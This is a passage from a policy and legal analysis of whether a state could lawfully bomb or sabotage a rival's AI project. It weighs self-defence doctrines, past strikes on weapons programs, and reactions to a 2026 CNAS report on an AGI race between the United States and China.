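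These games are very weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack. Even if the six runs of Two Moonshots were a fair sample of future crises, an outcome that appeared in none of them could still happen in more than a third of cases. The players also didn't have to put their cities in danger or explain a mistaken war to the public. Some may have tried bold moves to see what would happen, while others may have been more careful than a frightened president would be.

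A game's design can also determine its result. RAND builds each exercise in its series around an acute crisis, so the exercises cannot show how often ambiguous evidence would lead to one. Rich Girven, who writes about the series, describes the field as "still largely speculative" and presents the exercises mainly as practice, which seems the right way to use them.

CNAS wants the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete event or one that outsiders can observe. An exercise that began by telling the players that China was about to succeed would therefore skip the hardest part, which is judging whether that is true. The organisers could instead have some groups face a dangerous project and others a harmless one, give them all the same reports, and tell none of them which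 they faced. They could then count how often each group attacked, and how many players changed their minds when they could wait another month.

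## Whether a strike on uncertain evidence could be justified

A government that attacked a rival's AI project would have to justify the attack to allies, neutral countries and the UN Security Council, none of which would have seen all its evidence. No accepted legal test allows a state to attack another because the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, even if the government calculates that a 17% chance of the rival gaining a disabling advantage might be enough to favour attacking. A claim of self-defence depends on what the rival has done or is about to do, and the attacker has to prove it.

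### Three readings of self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise an attack, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto and would block any attack on their own AI projects. The other exception is self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

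Many governments read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally, as allowing self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". China's 2005 position paper on UN reform opposed amending or reinterpreting the article and left urgent threats to the Security Council, so a Chinese strike on an American laboratory would be hard to reconcile with China's stated position. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice counted only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, and it found no general rule limiting a state's armaments beyond the limits that state has accepted. On that reasoning, a country that built an AI able to disable every missile in China would not have committed an armed attack unless it used the AI.

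Other governments, including the American and British ones, think a state may use force shortly before it is attacked. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told the British that they would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that they had done nothing excessive. Lawyers still take their tests of imminence, necessity and proportionality largely from this exchange.

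Some lawyers consider Webster's wording too strict for threats that give no visible warning, such as terrorism and cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts preferred to ask whether the victim was about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. This "last window of opportunity" could close long before the attack itself. Australia's attorney-general endorsed nearly the same test that year. The test also requires that the other side already be clearly committed to launching an armed attack, a condition its users sometimes forget.

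| Possible trigger | Article 51 read literally | The *Caroline* standard | Last window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Fails. Research is not an armed attack | Fails. Weeks or months may remain for other measures | Comes closest. The chance to act may be closing, but nothing shows that the rival is committed to attacking |
| Declared superintelligence project | Fails. An announcement is not an armed attack | Fails, unless the rival also announces an attack | Fails. The rival has committed itself to building something, and later chances to act remain |
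| Sudden expansion of compute | Fails. A data centre is not an armed attack | Fails. Construction leaves a year or more for talks | Fails. The chips have many civilian uses, and later chances to act remain |

### Too early to be lawful, too late to work

Waiting for better evidence may not help a trailing state, because an attack on a rival's AI project could stop being useful before it becomes lawful. An attack can work only before the rival gains a disabling advantage. The danger becomes imminent, in the *Caroline* sense, only once the rival has decided to use that advantage, and the rival has little reason to make that decision before it knows what its systems can do.

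Suppose a rival starts building data centres in January 2027, fully automates its research a year later and gains a disabling advantage in January 2029. In 2030, its leaders consider using that advantage. A strike in 2028 might succeed, but no attack by the rival would be imminent. By 2030 the trailing state would have an excellent legal case for a strike, but it would no longer be able to carry one out.

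The last-window test was meant to solve this problem, and it does relax the timing requirement. But in late 2028 the trailing state would still have to show that its rival was committed to an attack that the rival had not yet discussed. It would also have to know when the window was closing. If its analysts' estimate could be wrong by five months in either direction, it would need to act by August 2028 to be safe. It would then have to tell the Security Council that no later opportunity existed, although by its own estimate the window might stay open until June 2029. Because progress is gradual, it could make the same claim every month with equally little proof.

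In some cases, the leading state might commit itself to hostile action before its AI gave it the capability. It might announce that it would disarm its rivals as soon as its AI allowed, or it might already be fighting one of them over Taiwan. The last-window argument would then be fairly strong. If the leading state's AI agents were already disabling the trailing state's military networks, the trailing state could probably rely on Article 51 itself. In all these cases, the decisive evidence would concern the leading state's hostile plans or actions, and a laboratory's records of who chooses its experiments would add very little.

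A covert cyberattack that spoils a training run without breaking anything may not count as a use of force, in which case the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. It could still violate the other country's sovereignty. States may sometimes respond to an unlawful act with a measure that would otherwise be unlawful, but that exception would not apply here because no general rule forbids a country from automating its research.

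Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, a member that trained above the agreed limit would be in breach. The treaty would do less to justify military strikes, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and countries that never signed would not be bound by the limit. The draft's plan to enforce the limit against non-members would therefore need a separate justification, probably from the Security Council.

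### Whether a bid for superintelligence is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja would answer this difficulty by treating the project itself as the aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is threatening its rivals' survival, and that its pursuit "can be considered an act of war". Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat to sabotage such a project "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this description fits the bid for dominance much better. In their view, a state that threatens sabotage is defending a balance of power, and its threat can be proportionate when the rival might escape nuclear deterrence altogether.

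The argument has some force, because a law that made a state wait until it could no longer resist would require it to accept its own destruction, and governments are unlikely to obey such a law. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly say that a rival's superintelligence would also threaten a state's survival.

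Their claim is weak as a description of present law, though. "Act of war" is an old diplomatic expression, and the UN Charter's right of self-defence depends on an armed attack. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists invasion, bombardment, blockade and similar acts of armed force, but not research.

The claim also depends on knowing that a project is a bid for dominance. The same training run could be a company's attempt to sell a better product, a government's attempt to avoid falling behind, or the start of a plan to disarm everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja write as though the pursuit of total power would be apparent, but a trailing state would have to infer it from the poor evidence described in earlier sections. Both superpowers might also be building superintelligence at the same time, each believing the other had committed the first act of war. If research alone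 justified an attack, each would have a justification for attacking the other, and Russia would have one for attacking either.

RAND's description does not settle the matter either, because all deterrence is coercive, including the threats that protect American cities from nuclear attack, and states lawfully coerce each other with tariffs and sanctions. But the court held in the same 1996 opinion that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using it would be. A standing threat to bomb any laboratory that automates its research would therefore be lawful only if the bombing would be, and under the tests above it usually wouldn't. This rule would not apply to a threat to cut off chip exports.

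The disagreement is partly about how the law will change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift towards accepting sabotage, and international law does sometimes change through what states do and what others accept. But a new rule would need to describe the forbidden activity in terms other governments could apply, and the argument over "fully automated" shows how far they are from having such a description. Until they have one, RAND's position is closer to current law.

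### Necessity, proportionality and civilian services

Even if other governments accepted that a project was dangerous enough to justify some response, the attacker would still have to show that it needed to use force and had used no more than it needed. In a 2003 judgment on American attacks against Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the test of necessity "strict and objective", so an attacker's sincere fear would not be enough.

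A trailing state has many alternatives to an attack. It could ask for inspections, use the new incident channel, restrict exports to the rival, speed up its own research, or disperse its nuclear forces so that a much more capable enemy could not be sure of destroying them. To justify an attack, it would have to explain why these would fail and why an attack would succeed. If bombing would delay the rival by only a few months, as the exercises described by Abecassis suggest, the attacker could hardly call the bombing necessary unless it had some use for those months.

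Proportionality is hardest to satisfy when the target is a shared data centre. Legally, it requires that the whole operation not exceed what is needed to stop the threat, and that the expected harm to civilians from each strike not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Before weighing that harm, the attacker must establish that the target is a military one, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action. A data centre that trains a commercial model may not qualify, even if a later version of the model could help an army.

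The civilian harm could be large. Cloud data centres run hospital records, payment systems and emergency services alongside AI research, often for customers in several countries. A frontier training run may occupy only a small part of a large site, so a missile aimed at it would also destroy much unrelated work. Delaney notes that the theory behind MAIM extends to strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. A gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and a substation supplying it may also supply a city.

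An attacker could reduce the harm by corrupting the training run or damaging equipment that serves only the research chips. Such an attack would be much easier to defend as proportionate, but it would require detailed knowledge of the site. A state with agents placed well enough to provide that knowledge might be able to keep watching the project instead of attacking it.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

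In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. This weakens Wildeford and Delaney's claim that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

Iran's strikes are still a poor precedent for attacking an AI project. Iran was already in an armed conflict, so it did not have to predict whether one was coming. It also did not need to know what any model in the buildings could do, because the strikes hurt an American company and its Gulf hosts whether the chips were training a frontier system or processing routine payments. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes the general motive as a wish to harm rivals, and an attacker with that aim can see fairly quickly whether it has succeeded. A state trying to stop automated research would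 have to find the right chips, and might never learn how much time it had gained.

The Iranian strikes also raise different legal questions from a preemptive attack on a rival's AI project. Critics of the strikes can ask whether a commercial data centre was a military target and whether Iran had any right to hit countries that hosted American companies, without having to decide whether a research program had become an imminent threat.

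### How other governments judged the evidence

When states have attacked weapons programs, other governments have tended to compare the attacker's intelligence with what international inspectors reported. They did so after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981. Israel told the Security Council that the reactor was meant for making bombs. It also made what was in effect a last-window argument, that the reactor would soon start operating and an attack after that would spread radiation over Baghdad. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) replied that its inspectors had found no sign that Iraq was diverting nuclear material. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

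Opinion of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor softened after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment program that the IAEA had missed. The discovery showed that a clean inspection report could be badly incomplete, though it did not prove that Israel had been right about the reactor. Governments had judged the attack on the best evidence they had in 1981, but some of it was poor.

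In 2003, by contrast, the United States overestimated Iraq's weapons programs. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and reports from defectors to the Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. The IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that some documents about uranium purchases were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, basing their formal legal case mostly on earlier Council resolutions rather than on the threat of an imminent Iraqi attack. Investigators found no stockpiles, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

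Two of the errors would be easy to repeat with AI. American analysts decided that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, when they were for ordinary rockets. Analysts could make the same mistake with advanced chips, on a much larger scale. They also treated Iraq's evasiveness as a sign of guilt, although Saddam Hussein had reasons to leave Iran unsure about his weapons. The Iraq case is a reason not to give too much weight to a refusal to open AI projects, even though Hendrycks and Khoja would eventually count such a refusal as confirmation of belligerence.

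The evidence about Iran in June 2025 was far more exact. IAEA inspectors had reported more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building one. Israel attacked, saying it had newer information, and nine days later the United States struck three nuclear sites. The leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while China condemned the American strikes as a serious violation of the UN Charter. The Security Council had condemned Israel's strike in 1981, but this time it passed no resolution condemning either country.

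An attacker on an AI project would have much weaker evidence than the United States had when it acted against Iran, the case to which Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, and governments still disagreed about what Iran meant to do with it, often according to whose side they were on. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was far less precise, even with the company's help. An attacker that relied on a similar estimate would probably persuade its allies and few others.

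Courts have wanted more than uncertain evidence. In the oil platforms case, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged one of its warships, and showed that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. The judges found the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". An AI project leaves no evidence as strong as those serial numbers to show that it is meant for an attack.

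### Planning for an American strike

Most discussion of MAIM assumes that the trailing state will attack. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS considers what the United States, the present leader by some months, might do if China were about to overtake it. He divides the race into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI;
- one of them is on the cusp of it;
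- one has AGI and the other does not;
- both have it.

The pressure to strike would be greatest when one country was on the cusp of AGI. But Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI's arrival proves "neither discrete nor observable". American officials might then believe that China was on the cusp when it was still far from AGI or already had it. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that took years, the United States could wait to see whether China was building anything that threatened it, so a claim that force was necessary would be premature.

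None of the report's nine recommendations mentions bombing. The closest is the proposed exercise on American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better technical methods for tracking progress towards AGI.

Press coverage focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and describes a passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account, Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. In these accounts, he discusses strikes as one option alongside diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. The Star's headline,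 *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is roughly fair to that position but stronger than the published recommendations. Collins's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), reads as an instruction.

Stokes went further at an online event in early September, though accounts of what he said differ. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports that he wanted agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) reports that he wanted them to identify the intelligence needed to provide grounds for such measures. The difference matters because agencies working on the first question might conclude that no available evidence would be enough, while agencies looking for grounds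 could repeat the mistakes of 2003.

Stokes later wrote on social media that he had meant the options facing whichever country fell behind, according to *他抛出导火索！美军轰炸中共国？* (王笃若, 2026), an article on a news site hostile to the Chinese government. That fits the phrase "laggard state". It also makes the proposal less unusual than it looked, since the United States would attack when it had lost its lead or was about to. But while the United States is still ahead, Beijing sees the stronger side discussing how to bomb the weaker one, which could make Chinese leaders more afraid of waiting.

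William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called such strikes extremely reckless because they would risk war between two nuclear powers over what data centres might do in the future. His objection is about imminence. Chinese outlets quoted him widely.

Guancha, a Shanghai news site, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but complained that such open discussion poisons the atmosphere. It argued that competition in technology gives no country a reason to declare war. In Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons. He expects AGI to be a foundation for almost all future technology, like the internet, which nobody would call a weapon. If Chinese officials think the same way, they will not accept that building AGI is an act of war.

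The harshest response came from Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*. Hu, a former editor of the nationalist state newspaper *Global Times*, stressed that he was writing as a private citizen because officials do not speculate publicly about such conflicts. He would treat a strike on a Chinese data centre as a declaration of war. He wrote that China should respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He said his purpose was to deter a war, and he urged China to expand its arsenal past 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

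Hu's plan would create the danger Delaney described, because Americans could mistake the incoming missiles for nuclear ones. However, China would have a simpler legal case than the United States. American bombing of a data centre in China would be an armed attack under any reading of Article 51, so China could claim self-defence without proving anything about AI. Its response would still have to be proportionate, and strikes on Hu's list of targets might not be.
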